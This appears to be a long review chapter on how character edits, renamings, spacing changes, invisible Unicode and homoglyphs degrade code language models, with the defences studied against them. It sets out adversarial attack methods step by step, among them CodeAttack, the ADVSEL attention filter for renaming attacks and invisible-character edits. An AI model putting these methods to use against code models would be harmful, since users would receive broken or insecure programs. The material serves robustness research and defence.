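Random capitals did more harm than typos on HumanEval, although they leave every letter in place and a person can read them easily. Fragmentation may explain this, since a word like "FilTer" loses its usual token, but the capitals also affect more of the text. In Rabbi and colleagues' example of the same two edits, the typos changed two letters in a sentence and the capitals changed about ten.

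Liu and colleagues conclude that word-level edits do the most damage. Among ordinary edits, replacing words with synonyms usually hurt Llama-3-8B more than misspelling them. But among the OpenAttack methods on MBPP, the character-level DeepWordBug did about as much harm as the attacks that replace whole words. Word-level edits do more damage on average partly because three of the six word-level methods come from OpenAttack, compared with one of the five character-level methods.

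OpenAttack's large losses also call for some caution. In a manual check of 381 edited prompts, its edits were more aggressive than ReCode's and sometimes damaged the meaning. DeepWordBug, for instance, replaced the Latin "e" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. Some of the percentages are also calculated from different baselines. CodeGen-2B scored 23% on HumanEval both with ordinary typos and with DeepWordBug, but the study reports a 10% loss for the typos and a 45% loss for DeepWordBug.

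Edits to the function name hardly affected Llama-3-8B. On HumanEval, random capitals in the name, such as "rolLing_Max" for "rolling_max", left its score unchanged at 57.9%, and typos in the name raised it slightly. Each of these edits lowered the older GPT-J's score by 21%. CodeLlama-7B seems to have lost even more, 44% from random capitals, but this was a loss of only four tasks, since it had solved just 9 of the 164 before the edit.

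Putting random capitals in the function name left the pass rate at 57.9%, but it changed the result on 12 of the 164 tasks. Six tasks must therefore have gone from pass to fail, and six from fail to pass.

### Three more programming languages

Rabbi and colleagues adapted ReCode's edits to Java, C++ and JavaScript. In one example, CodeGen-6B used the standard method when asked to write a function called "greatestCommonDivisor". When they changed the name to "grewtestCommonDivisor", the model wrote a loop that returns 5 for the numbers 3 and 5. The prompt still said "greatest common divisor" in its description and gave the right answer, 1, as an example.

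They made five versions of every prompt for each kind of edit. These are the results for the two newest of their six models under the stricter tests:

| Model | Language | Original | Description edited, all 5 pass | Description edited, at least 3 pass | Name edited, all 5 pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder-7B | Java | 63% | 42% | 56% | 51% |
| Magicoder-7B | C++ | 55% | 37% | 49% | 44% |
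| Magicoder-7B | JavaScript | 51% | 30% | 48% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Java | 55% | 27% | 47% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | C++ | 57% | 38% | 53% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | JavaScript | 60% | 35% | 53% | 40% |

The description edits include synonyms, changes of tense and translation into another language and back, so typos account for only part of these losses.

The measured loss depends heavily on how many of the five edited versions of a prompt must pass. Qwen lost half of its Java score when all five had to pass, but only about a seventh when three were enough. The strict count also penalises ordinary randomness, because the models ran on a setting that lets their output vary. The original score comes from a single attempt per task, so five attempts at the unedited prompt would have been a fairer baseline.

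Rabbi and colleagues describe C++ as the language most sensitive to edits overall. But in these two models, edits to names and descriptions hurt C++ about as much as the other languages, or less. Larger models weren't reliably more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

### When an edit fixes the program

Some prompt edits lead a model to write a correct program where the original prompt produced a wrong one. In the security study, Qwen3-Coder's original program for one Python prompt did not check the ID's characters, but changing the words "user ID" in the prompt led it to add that check.

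Akli and colleagues studied such improvements in ten models. They rewrote the 164 HumanEval tasks and 1,055 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems with much longer descriptions. Their edits replaced precise words with vaguer ones, deleted a requirement, or added typos and formatting errors.

The typos and formatting errors did the least harm. Akli and colleagues report an average loss of 1.5% on HumanEval and 0.4% on LiveCodeBench, although their HumanEval scores for each model imply an average loss of about 1 point. GPT-5-mini lost 3.0 points on HumanEval and gained 0.7 on LiveCodeBench, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost nothing on HumanEval and 0.4 on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5-mini also wrote the edits. A separate model judged that at least 96% of them read like something a real developer might write, so they test how models handle careless writing rather than deliberate attacks.

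Vaguer wording lowered HumanEval scores by an average of 7.1 points, and deleting a requirement lowered them by 11.8. On LiveCodeBench, the same changes lowered scores by only 0.2 and 0.9 points. Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A HumanEval description averages 231 characters, so most of its information appears once, while a LiveCodeBench problem repeats much of its information in its constraints, input format and several worked examples. This agrees with the earlier finding that the most damaging edits affect information found nowhere else in the prompt.

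The explanation fits typos less well. The models' average clean score was 73% on HumanEval but only 24% on LiveCodeBench, so they had fewer points to lose on LiveCodeBench. Relative to those scores, typos and formatting errors lowered performance by 1.4% on HumanEval and 1.7% on LiveCodeBench. The longer descriptions did not visibly reduce the effect of these errors.

The small net changes on LiveCodeBench also hide many changes in both directions. Vaguer wording fixed an average of 41 programs per model and broke 43. On HumanEval, it fixed 8 and broke about 20.

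One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the shortest trip that visits every city on a road network. The answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path through the network, but the model subtracted the longest single road. After Akli and colleagues deleted a line that gave the maximum length of a road, the model wrote the correct formula. They think the line had steered the model towards a memorised shortcut. This is plausible, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result, and any change to the prompt might have had the same effect.

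The paper's main evidence that some prompts are misleading is that vaguer wording fixed 69 tasks in at least two models. Coincidence could produce nearly as many. If each model's 41 or so improvements fell on tasks at random, about 59 of the 1,055 tasks would improve in two or more of the ten models. Coincidence is a weaker explanation for the 15 tasks that improved in three or more models, since about 6 would be expected at random. But some excess over 6 is likely even without misleading prompts, because tasks at the edge of several models' ability are the most likely to go from failing to passing.

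Edits that improve the program hardly matter to an attacker, whose search discards them, but they matter when measuring the effect of accidental typos. The score can fall only slightly even when many users get a worse program, because almost as many get a better one.

### Reasoning before writing code

In mathematics, the better evidence suggests that written-out reasoning helps models cope with typos, but the results for code are mixed. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) edited the descriptions of 210 difficult Python problems and 298 longer, more practical ones, then compared how the same models performed when they reasoned first and when they wrote code directly. The character edits were random capitals, swapped letters and replaced letters.

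Reasoning didn't help consistently, even on unedited prompts. Its effect depended on the model, the kind of task and how explicit the prompt was. When prompts were edited, models using reasoning handled changes to sentence structure better than character noise such as typos. The models compared have 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's much larger reasoning models.

In one example, an edit changed the model's reasoning. The task was to put jobs in order, given when each one arrives and how long it takes. With the clean prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B planned to sort all the jobs by length. With random capitals in the description, it planned to step through time and choose among the jobs that had arrived, which is closer to what the task requires. Neither program would work as printed, because the first ignores arrival times and the second never removes a finished job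 from its list, so it would run forever.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty early in its answer, measured by how evenly it spread probability over possible next tokens, predicted that its program would fail. Uncertainty predicted failure only slightly better than guessing, scoring 0.55 to 0.60 where guessing scores 0.5. A user therefore can't rely on early uncertainty to tell whether a typo will make the program fail.

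### What an average score hides

An average loss at one edit rate doesn't show how small an edit it takes to break a particular task. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measure this directly. They define the minimal distance to failure for a task t and a model M as

Δ(t, M) = the smallest distance between t and any rewording x on which M fails

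One way to estimate a model's robustness to rewording is to generate many rewordings of a task, sort them by their distance from the original, and test the nearest first until the model fails. The distance of the last rewording that worked is recorded along with that of the first failure, because there may be no possible wording between the two. Each distance is then averaged over all the tasks to measure the model's robustness.

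Which of two models looks more robust can depend on how many edits researchers choose to make to each prompt. Suppose model A fails two of four tasks after one edit and the other two after nine, while model B fails all four after five. In this invented example, a task that fails after some number of edits also fails after any larger number. A benchmark with three edits per prompt would show A failing half the tasks and B failing none. With six edits, A would still fail half, but B would fail all four.

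Both models have an average distance to failure of 5, so this measure can also hide the difference between them. An attacker would prefer to target A, because two of its tasks break after a single edit. The full list of distances is more informative than any average.

In experiments on Java tasks, Paul and colleagues found that models were less robust on more complex tasks and on advanced topics such as data structures and programs that do several things at once. They could also rank the four models they tested with confidence, but all four (Codex, Llama2-13B, Falcon and Gemini Pro 1.0) are old.

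The study changes whole words and leaves out spelling errors, on the grounds that software could correct them automatically. Some of its replacements change the task, such as "protagonist" for "character" in a request to replace one character with another. It also counts a failure whenever the new program behaves differently from the first one, even if the first was wrong and the new one is right.

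The same procedure would work for typos if it edited characters instead of rewording sentences and used tests that check for correct answers. For tasks like the archive function, the smallest edit that leads to an insecure program is already known to be a single character.

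## What happens when the source code itself is edited

In many coding tasks, the model receives an existing program to repair, translate or explain. An attacker who edits the program has less freedom than one who edits a description, because a stray character can stop the program from running.

### What an attacker can change

Take this invented Python function:

```python
def total_price(items):
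    # add up the basket
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total = total + item.price
    return total
```

Changing "return" to "retrun" makes the program invalid. Changing only the last "total" to "totl" causes an error when the program runs, because no variable has that name. But if the attacker renames the variable everywhere, the program does exactly what it did before. Changing the text of the comment doesn't affect what the program does either. The spaces around "=" and "+" are optional, but Python uses the spaces at the start of each line to group lines together.

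An attacker can't safely rename "price", because the objects in the basket are defined elsewhere. Renaming the function also means updating every call to it.

Edits that preserve a program's behaviour are a cleaner test than typos, because a typo can change the task. After a consistent renaming, the right answer stays the same, and researchers can check this by running the program. But such edits don't isolate the effect of changing the tokens, because a new name can suggest a different meaning and odd spacing can look out of place.

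### One name in two styles

Programmers join the words in a name by convention. Java variables usually use camelCase, as in "sortedLst", and Python variables use snake_case, as in "sorted_lst". Llama 3's tokeniser splits these two names differently:

| Name | Tokens |
|---|---|
| sortedLst | sorted, L, st |
| sorted_lst | sorted, _lst |

A programmer reads both "sorted_lst" and "sortedLst" as "sorted list". But in the second name, which follows the Java style, the tokenizer splits "Lst" into "L" and "st", neither of which suggests a list. All capitals, the usual style for constants, can also break up ordinary words. The tokenizer keeps "possible" as a single token but splits "POSSIBLE" into "POSS" and "IBLE".

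### How often a change of style changes the result

*TokDrift*, published in October 2025, measured how often such changes affect a model's success. It used eight benchmarks with a total of 1,546 programs:

| Task | Benchmarks | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | HumanEval-Fix, in Python and Java | 164 each |
| Summarise the code | HumanEval-Explain, in Python and Java | 164 each |
| Translate the code | Avatar, Python to Java and Java to Python | 244 and 246 |
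| Translate the code | CodeNet, Python to Java and Java to Python | 200 each |

An answer counted as correct if it passed the tests. For summaries, the model wrote a new program from its own summary, and the tests ran on that program.

The researchers applied 24 rules, one at a time. Six changed the style of names, from camelCase in Java or snake_case in Python to each of the other common styles. The other eighteen added a space next to an operator or bracket, such as by writing "( )" instead of "()". They left library names unchanged and updated the tests to match the new names.

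The experiments covered nine models from the Llama-3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families, run on their most predictable setting. The main measure, sensitivity, is the share of altered programs for which the model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It averaged 9.26% for naming rules and 8.29% for spacing rules.

Accuracy changed much less because many new failures and new successes cancelled out. Averaged over the nine models, the rules' effects ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.3. The largest loss for a single model came from adding a space after every operator, which lowered Llama-8B's accuracy on Java programs from 43.2% to 34.9%.

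In one translation task, a model named its factorial function "comb" but later called it "combin", so the program failed. Adding a space after the dot in ".factorial" in the original code led to a correct translation.

Larger models were usually less sensitive to spacing, but size made no significant difference for names. These are the sensitivities for the small, medium and large models in each family:

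| Family | Sizes | Naming rules | Spacing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 3B, 8B, 70B | 11.5%, 10.7%, 9.4% | 10.2%, 11.0%, 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.5B, 7B, 32B | 7.7%, 8.0%, 8.3% | 7.1%, 8.9%, 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3B, 6.7B, 33B | 9.9%, 9.0%, 9.0% | 8.4%, 8.7%, 6.3% |

### Are the token boundaries responsible?

To find out, the researchers separated programs in which at least one name was now split at different places from those in which every name kept its old boundaries. For the largest model in each family, the sensitivities were:

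| Model | Naming: same boundaries | Naming: new boundaries | Spacing: same boundaries | Spacing: new boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 8.1% | 11.2% | 7.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 6.6% | 10.6% | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 6.6% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 7.1% |

Results changed more often when the token boundaries moved, in every model and for both kinds of rule. This is good evidence that segmentation matters, but its effect seems limited. Under the naming rules, 10.6% of Qwen's results changed when the boundaries moved, compared with 6.6% when they stayed the same. Across the table, this difference is only about a fifth to two-fifths of the rate for programs with new boundaries. Even that may overstate the effect of segmentation, because longer programs contain more names, so they are more likely to get new boundaries and may also be harder.

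The number of pieces doesn't seem to matter. Some renamings merged pieces instead of splitting them, and in the largest Qwen and DeepSeek models, merging changed the result about as often as splitting did (11.4% against 10.8% for Qwen, and 10.6% for both in DeepSeek). Only 105 to 123 programs per model had merged pieces, so small differences could be due to chance.

*TokDrift* also suggests that models struggle with spacing they have rarely seen. On GitHub, the version with the added space was always rarer than the usual one. But rarity doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy falls. A space between a closing bracket and a dot, the rarest pattern in Java, lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 points. A space between a dot and a name was far more common but lowered it by 1.2 points. A space before a name often changes how the name is split, as it does with "factorial", so segmentation is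 the better explanation in this case.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the representations of the original and altered code were almost unrelated in the first layer and became similar in the middle layers. This fits the earlier finding that models rebuild words in their early layers. For a few spacing rules, including the one that separates two brackets, the representations stayed quite different.

### CodeAttack: targeted edits to programs

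*TokDrift* applied its rules everywhere and didn't search for the most harmful changes. Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, had already built a targeted attack on models that translate, repair and summarise code. It works as follows:

1. **Rank the tokens.** Compute a version of the leave-one-out score, replacing each token with a mask and adding up the model's scores over the whole correct output.
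2. **Find replacements.** Mask a high-ranked token and have CodeBERT, a small model trained on code, suggest 50 tokens to fill the gap. The attack can also insert, delete or replace an operator, a category that includes brackets and punctuation.
3. **Filter them.** A name may replace only a name, and a keyword only a keyword. A replacement may contain at most one operator more or fewer than the original.
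4. **Test them.** Try the remaining replacements until the quality of the output falls by a set amount. The attack may change at most 40% of the tokens, and the edited code must stay similar to the original by an automatic measure.

The attack needs the model's output scores but not its weights. The filters are necessary because attacks designed for ordinary text produce nonsense in code. TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, changed the Java keyword "void" to "cancelling".

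These are the results for two of the four models, translating between C# and Java, repairing Java and summarising PHP:

| Task | Model | Quality before | Quality after | Success rate | Queries | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | CodeT5 | 74.0 | 61.7 | 89.3% | 37 | 2.6 |
| Translation | CodeBERT | 71.2 | 54.1 | 97.7% | 26 | 1.7 |
| Repair | CodeT5 | 61.1 | 53.2 | 99.4% | 31 | 2.1 |
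| Repair | CodeBERT | 61.3 | 52.0 | 99.4% | 26 | 1.6 |
| Summary | CodeT5 | 20.1 | 11.1 | 82.8% | 315 | 10.1 |
| Summary | CodeBERT | 19.8 | 10.9 | 88.3% | 204 | 2.6 |

The quality scores, CodeBLEU for code and BLEU for summaries, measure how closely the output matches a reference answer. Summaries lost almost half their score. The damage was less dramatic than the success rates alone would suggest, especially for repair, where the edits had a 99% success rate but lowered the score by only 8 to 9 points.

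Some of the loss would occur even if the model translated every program correctly. If the attack renames a variable or changes "+" to "-", a faithful translation will include the change and match the reference less closely. Many of the edited programs were also broken. People who checked a sample found correct syntax in only 70% of the C# programs, 60% of the Java ones and 76% of the Python ones. *CodeAttack* is therefore a less clean test than consistent renaming.

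Ranking the tokens used fewer queries and lowered quality more than choosing them at random, but the success rates were similar.

Broken subwords probably play a small part in these results. CodeBERT generates replacements that it predicts are likely in context, so many of them should be familiar tokens. The attack mostly works by replacing a useful name or symbol with a plausible but wrong one.

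### Using attention to choose the edits

Later attacks were designed to use fewer queries. *AACEGEN Attention Guided Adversarial Code Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2024) used the target model's attention to guide the edits. In *Cost-Effective Adversarial Attacks Against Code LLM With Model Attention*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea in ADVSEL, a filter that works with existing attacks.

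Renamings that fooled a model usually changed its attention more than similar ones that didn't, but a large change wasn't enough to fool it. Of 380 failed renamings that shifted attention more than a successful one did, about 7% made the model more confident in the right answer. The rest lowered its confidence, but not by enough to change the answer.

ADVSEL therefore checks both the size and the direction of the change:

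1. An existing attack proposes a batch of renamings.
2. ADVSEL runs each edited program through the first half of the model's layers and measures how far attention has moved from the original pattern.
3. A small classifier reads the internal values at that point and estimates how much less likely the correct label has become.
4. ADVSEL combines the two rankings and sends only the better half of the candidates through the remaining layers.

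Sun and colleagues added the filter to three renaming attacks and tested them on five models. These are the results for one of the attacks, ALERT, on CodeT5:

| Task | Success: ALERT | Success: with ADVSEL | Queries: ALERT | Queries: with ADVSEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the code vulnerable? | 85.6% | 85.1% | 217 | 134 |
| Do two programs do the same thing? | 16.8% | 16.6% | 2,122 | 1,081 |
| What kind of defect does it have? | 82.4% | 80.9% | 277 | 168 |
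| Does the comment match the code? | 47.2% | 46.5% | 687 | 374 |

Across all models and tasks, the filter lowered success rates by an average of 0.6 to 0.7 points and reduced queries by 35% to 43%. With a limit of 300 queries per program, the filter raised the success rate because the attack used fewer queries on unpromising names.

The query count overstates the saving, because every rejected candidate still goes through half the model. If half the candidates are rejected at that point and the rest go through every layer, total computation falls by 25%, close to the 21% reduction in running time that Sun and colleagues measured.

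It is also unclear how much the attention ranking adds. Keeping a random half of the candidates instead lowered ALERT's success rate on the vulnerability tests from 85.1% to 82.1%. The ranking mattered much more for another attack, WIR-Random, whose success rate on pairs of programs fell from 24.8% to 14.6% with random selection.

Sun and colleagues call this a gray-box attack because it uses the model's output probabilities and some internal values, but not its gradients. An attacker who can only send text to a chat service couldn't run it. The five models are also small and old by current standards. The attack chooses among complete replacement names rather than trying to break tokens, and a name can mislead the model whether or not the tokenizer splits it.

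### Characters that a reviewer can't see

Another way to edit code is to change the characters without changing what appears on screen. Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, tested four such edits on 300 JavaScript solutions to programming problems:

- **Reordering** stores a stretch of code backwards and adds a control character that makes the screen show it in the right order.
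- **Invisible characters** adds a character with no visible shape after each original one.
- **Deletions** puts an "a" and a backspace before each character, so the "a" doesn't appear on screen.
- **Homoglyphs** replaces characters with others that look identical.

The edits covered 20% to 100% of the code, starting from the beginning. For homoglyphs, the percentage applied only to characters that have an identical-looking substitute, so this edit changed fewer characters than the others.

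The researchers gave three GPT models each program with its correct description and asked whether the two matched. The right answer was always "Yes". Correctness is the share of "Yes" answers, which was 100% for unedited code. With edits covering 20% and 100% of the code, it was:

| Edit | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 73%, 16% | 46%, 22% | 1%, 2% |
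| Invisible characters | 66%, 48% | 66%, 57% | 1%, 0% |
| Deletions | 60%, 15% | 35%, 11% | 1%, 1% |
| Homoglyphs | 87%, 68% | 84%, 64% | 1%, 0% |

The confidence measure starts from the probability the model gave its one-word answer. A correct answer scores that probability minus the average for clean code, while any wrong answer scores −100. Wen and colleagues average these scores and add back the clean average. GPT-4o's clean average was about 81%, so its "confidence" fell to about −18% when nearly every answer was wrong. That number mostly reflects the correctness score and doesn't show how sure GPT-4o was when it answered "No".

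The GPT-3.5 models got worse as more of the code changed, whereas GPT-4o answered "No" almost every time, even at the lowest level of editing. Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o has a safeguard that detects special characters and rejects the code, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it does or whether it failed to read the code. "No" is also a defensible answer, because many of the edited programs wouldn't run.

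The test included no mismatched descriptions, so a model that always answered "Yes" would have scored 100%. The experiment shows models rejecting good code, but it does not test the threat that concerns Wen and colleagues, in which a model approves harmful code and the hidden characters disappear when someone copies it.

These edits disrupt the tokens, and the added "a" can merge with a neighbouring letter, much as the capital A did in Zhuo and colleagues' experiment. But reordering and homoglyphs also change the characters the model receives, so the results can't show how much of the harm comes from segmentation.

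Newer models recognise many, but not all, look-alike characters. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes a look-alike for the digit 7 that people can read easily but most popular models, including Gemini, couldn't identify.

### Broken pieces or misleading names

Renaming a variable changes both its tokens and what it suggests to the model. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, compared neutral names such as "var0" and "func1" with misleading names taken from an unrelated program. The model had to choose between the correct description and that of the other program:

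| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Neutral and misleading names both replaced the original tokens, but in three of the four models only the misleading names did much harm. Misleading names also did the most harm in code completion, where DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed 86% of programs correctly with the original names, 89% with neutral names and 57% with misleading ones.

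Names mattered much less when the surrounding code made the answer clear. Shen and colleagues asked models for a variable's type, such as number or list, when it was clear from nearby code. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by no more than 3.2 points.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) found a similar pattern when models had to predict a program's output. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with uninformative ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. Human accuracy was nearly the same for both kinds of renaming (38.7% and 38.0%).

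Neutral names such as "var0" are a weak test of fragmentation, however, because they consist of short, common pieces. Random strings are a better test, since they usually break into many unfamiliar tokens. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an earlier study of CodeBERT and related models in which misleading names did more harm than random strings, so for those older models, at least, misleading meaning was worse than fragmentation.

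An attacker doesn't need strange-looking names. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) describes an attack on models that find code matching a written query. The attack renames identifiers, favouring names that resemble words in the query. It was only slightly less effective when the new names had to keep their camelCase or snake_case style.

Token boundaries can cause errors even when no names are involved and nothing has been edited. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested models that predict what a program does as it runs. One task was to split the text "a-.-.b" at the separator "-.". The separator is a single token on its own, but that token doesn't appear in the tokenised text because its characters have merged with their neighbours. The model gave the wrong result.

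The missing experiment is one that misspells a name consistently, such as writing "totl" for "total" throughout a program. This would break the familiar token while leaving the program's behaviour unchanged and the name readable. Comparing the results with those for a misleading name with the same number of tokens would show how much harm comes from the broken word and how much from the wrong meaning.

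## Detecting, repairing and training against broken subwords

A program can check a prompt for the word fragments that typos leave behind, then correct or reject the text before the model reads it. Alternatively, developers can change the model or its tokeniser so that broken words do less harm.

### How to spot a broken word

Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is, given the text before it:

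surprisal = −log₂ p(token | preceding text)

A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/65,536 has a surprisal of 16 bits. A small language model can supply these probabilities with little compute. In "please retrn the book", the pieces of "retrn" would have high surprisal, so a detector could flag them for exceeding a set surprisal threshold.

Counting pieces per character requires only the tokeniser. Under the invented merge list used earlier, "return" is one piece for six characters, a ratio of 0.17, while the misspelt "retrn" is four pieces for five characters, a ratio of 0.8.

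Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, use the inverse ratio. Their filter calculates the average number of characters per token over the whole prompt and flags the prompt if the result is too low. They designed it to catch text in ciphers and other encodings, not typos. In their example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens under GPT-4o's tokeniser, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher moves every letter three places along the alphabet, it takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

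The best threshold was 2.69 for Qwen 3's tokeniser, 2.71 for Llama 3.2's, 2.81 for Gemma 3's and 2.92 for GPT-4o's. In tests on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, every threshold sorted at least 99% of the texts correctly. Perplexity, which is based on a text's average surprisal, didn't clearly separate the English prompts from the encoded versions when three small models calculated it.

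However, a single typo hardly changes the average number of characters per token. Suppose a 60-word prompt has 300 characters and 66 tokens, or 4.5 characters per token. A typo that adds three tokens lowers this to 4.3. Reaching Llama's threshold would take about 15 words broken this way.

Zychlinski and Kainan also apply the filter to a sliding window over the prompt, five tokens long in their example. A window of that size would catch many typos, but also ordinary short words. The phrase "if I go to a" has 13 characters in five tokens, counting the space before each word, or only 2.6 characters per token.

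### Why ordinary text causes false alarms

These methods all detect unusual text, but unusual text can be correct. Rare surnames, the names of new drugs and many names in programs are hard to predict and often split into several tokens. Llama 3's tokeniser, for example, cuts "sortedLst" into three. Code also contains many short symbols. The line "x[i] = y[j]" has 11 characters and might take seven tokens, or 1.6 characters per token, well below every threshold. High accuracy on English prompts is therefore a poor guide to how the filter would perform on code.

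The filter also fails on Chinese and Arabic, where normal text has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan solve this by also running the prompt through the older GPT-2 tokeniser, which handles these scripts badly. It splits a three-character Chinese greeting into six tokens, most of which represent only part of a character. Converting each token back to text separately makes the combined text longer than the original, while text in the Latin alphabet stays the same length. The filter can use this difference to avoid treating Chinese or Arabic as encoded English, but this doesn't help it detect damaged text in those languages.

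For ordinary typos, Zhu and colleagues combined three signals: the rarity of the word, its surprisal and its pieces per character. Their detector flagged a word when most of the signals agreed. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged words that really were misspelt (precision) with the share of misspelt words that the detector flagged (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

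With swaps in a tenth of the words, the detector scored 0.77 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Pieces per character alone scored 0.70 to 0.75. Fragmentation is therefore a useful sign of a typo, but it isn't reliable enough for a program to rewrite every flagged word.

None of these signals can find a changed number, such as 84 for 48, and no dictionary can show that it is wrong.

### Correcting the flagged words

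Zhu and colleagues then built a repair step that worked without access to the original text. The first version replaced each flagged word with the most common dictionary word within two character edits. A stricter version allowed only one edit and left the word unchanged if it found no good candidate. The first version restored 67% of the misspelt words, and the stricter one restored 70%.

In tests on four models and two benchmarks, GSM8K and BoolQ, the defence did not significantly recover accuracy in any of the eight combinations, and it significantly reduced accuracy in one. It did not significantly reduce accuracy on clean prompts.

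A 70% repair rate leaves most prompts damaged. If a problem contains five misspelt words and each repair succeeds independently, the chance of restoring all five is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

The failed repairs can also do new damage, because a wrong but familiar word changes the meaning without any sign of an error. Partial repair had already proved unreliable in the experiments that restored only the attention or only the content. However, each combination was tested on only 100 questions, so the test may have missed gains of a few points from the defence.

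Giving the model the exact tokens of the clean prompt restored all the lost accuracy. This result was guaranteed, because those tokens are the clean prompt, but Zhu and colleagues take it as evidence that typos damage the input and not the model's ability to reason.

### Spell-checkers and rewriting

Zhu and colleagues also tried simpler repairs on Llama-3.1-8B. They report the results as shares of the lost accuracy, which makes small changes look large. In percentage points, the changes were:

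| Method | BoolQ, keyboard errors | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, keyboard errors | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Prompt that mentions possible errors | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| The model rewrites the prompt first | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B rewrites the prompt | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Typos had lowered scores by 10 to 16 points in the tests for the first three rows and by 7 to 21 points in those for the last row.

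The spell-checker changed the score by only one to four questions out of 100, too few to show whether it helps or harms. Zhu and colleagues attribute its losses on swaps to corrections that produced real but wrong words.

When Llama rewrote the prompt itself, its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 73% to 13%. Zhu and colleagues found that it had changed parts of the passage that the question depended on. Because 13% is far below what guessing would achieve, the model probably also failed to give a usable answer in many cases. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, recovered all the accuracy lost to keyboard errors on BoolQ but none on GSM8K. Lost numbers can explain part of the failure on GSM8K, but a model of that size should have been able to correct many of the other words.

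Automatic correction is riskier in long texts, which contain more correct words to damage. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues replaced unusual tokens in the prompt with the nearest familiar form. The replacements lowered BoolQ accuracy from 64% to 53% with keyboard errors and from 83% to 65% with swaps.

### Telling the model what to remove

Instructions worked much better against invisible characters. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, an earlier version of their study, told Qwen3-30B to remove the inserted characters before solving GSM8K problems. With one invisible character after each visible one, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 72.8% in thinking mode. They also tried an instruction and a worked example in the model's normal mode:

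| Mode and prompt | One character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, no instruction | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Thinking, with instruction | 72.8% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Normal, no instruction | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Normal, with instruction | 66.0% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| Normal, with one example | 78.8% | 20.8% | 8.5% |

The instruction made the model much more likely to write out a clean copy of the problem. In normal mode with one inserted character, 22% of responses contained a correct copy without the instruction, 82% with it and 87.5% with the example. The benefit was much smaller with two or three inserted characters, where the model could rarely read the problem.

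Regular noise is easier to undo than a typo because every original letter is still there and one rule removes all the noise. A short program could delete the invisible characters and recover the exact text without a language model. No such rule exists for typos, since "fom" could be "from", "form", "foam" or "for", and only the context can show which. If the missing letter was part of a name, even the context may not help.

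The model wrote whole words at once, even when the worked example spelled out its clean copy letter by letter, so it didn't seem to be following a rule of skipping every second character. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that it recovers the meaning inside its layers and writes the clean problem from that. This may explain why it did worse when the noise was more varied, even though a program could delete varied invisible characters just as easily.

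### An early word-recognition defence

The idea of correcting words before classification is older than these models. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a separate network in front of the classifier to predict each word's intended form from its first letter, last letter, unordered middle letters and surrounding words. On film reviews, one well-chosen character edit lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the defence raised it to 75%.

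That test assumed that the attacker would not change short words or the first or last letter of longer ones. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who built Charmer, objected that real attackers have no reason to accept such limits. The recogniser relies most on the first and last letters, so an attacker who knows this would edit them. The limits help keep the text readable, but a person can usually read a sentence with one wrong initial letter.

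### Training on varied segmentations

Another approach is to train the model on different splits of the same word. BPE-dropout, which Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita introduced in 2020, randomly skips some of the tokeniser's merges during training. With the invented merge list, skipping t+u in "return" gives re, t, u, r, n instead of one token. The tokeniser works normally when people use the model, so their prompts don't get longer.

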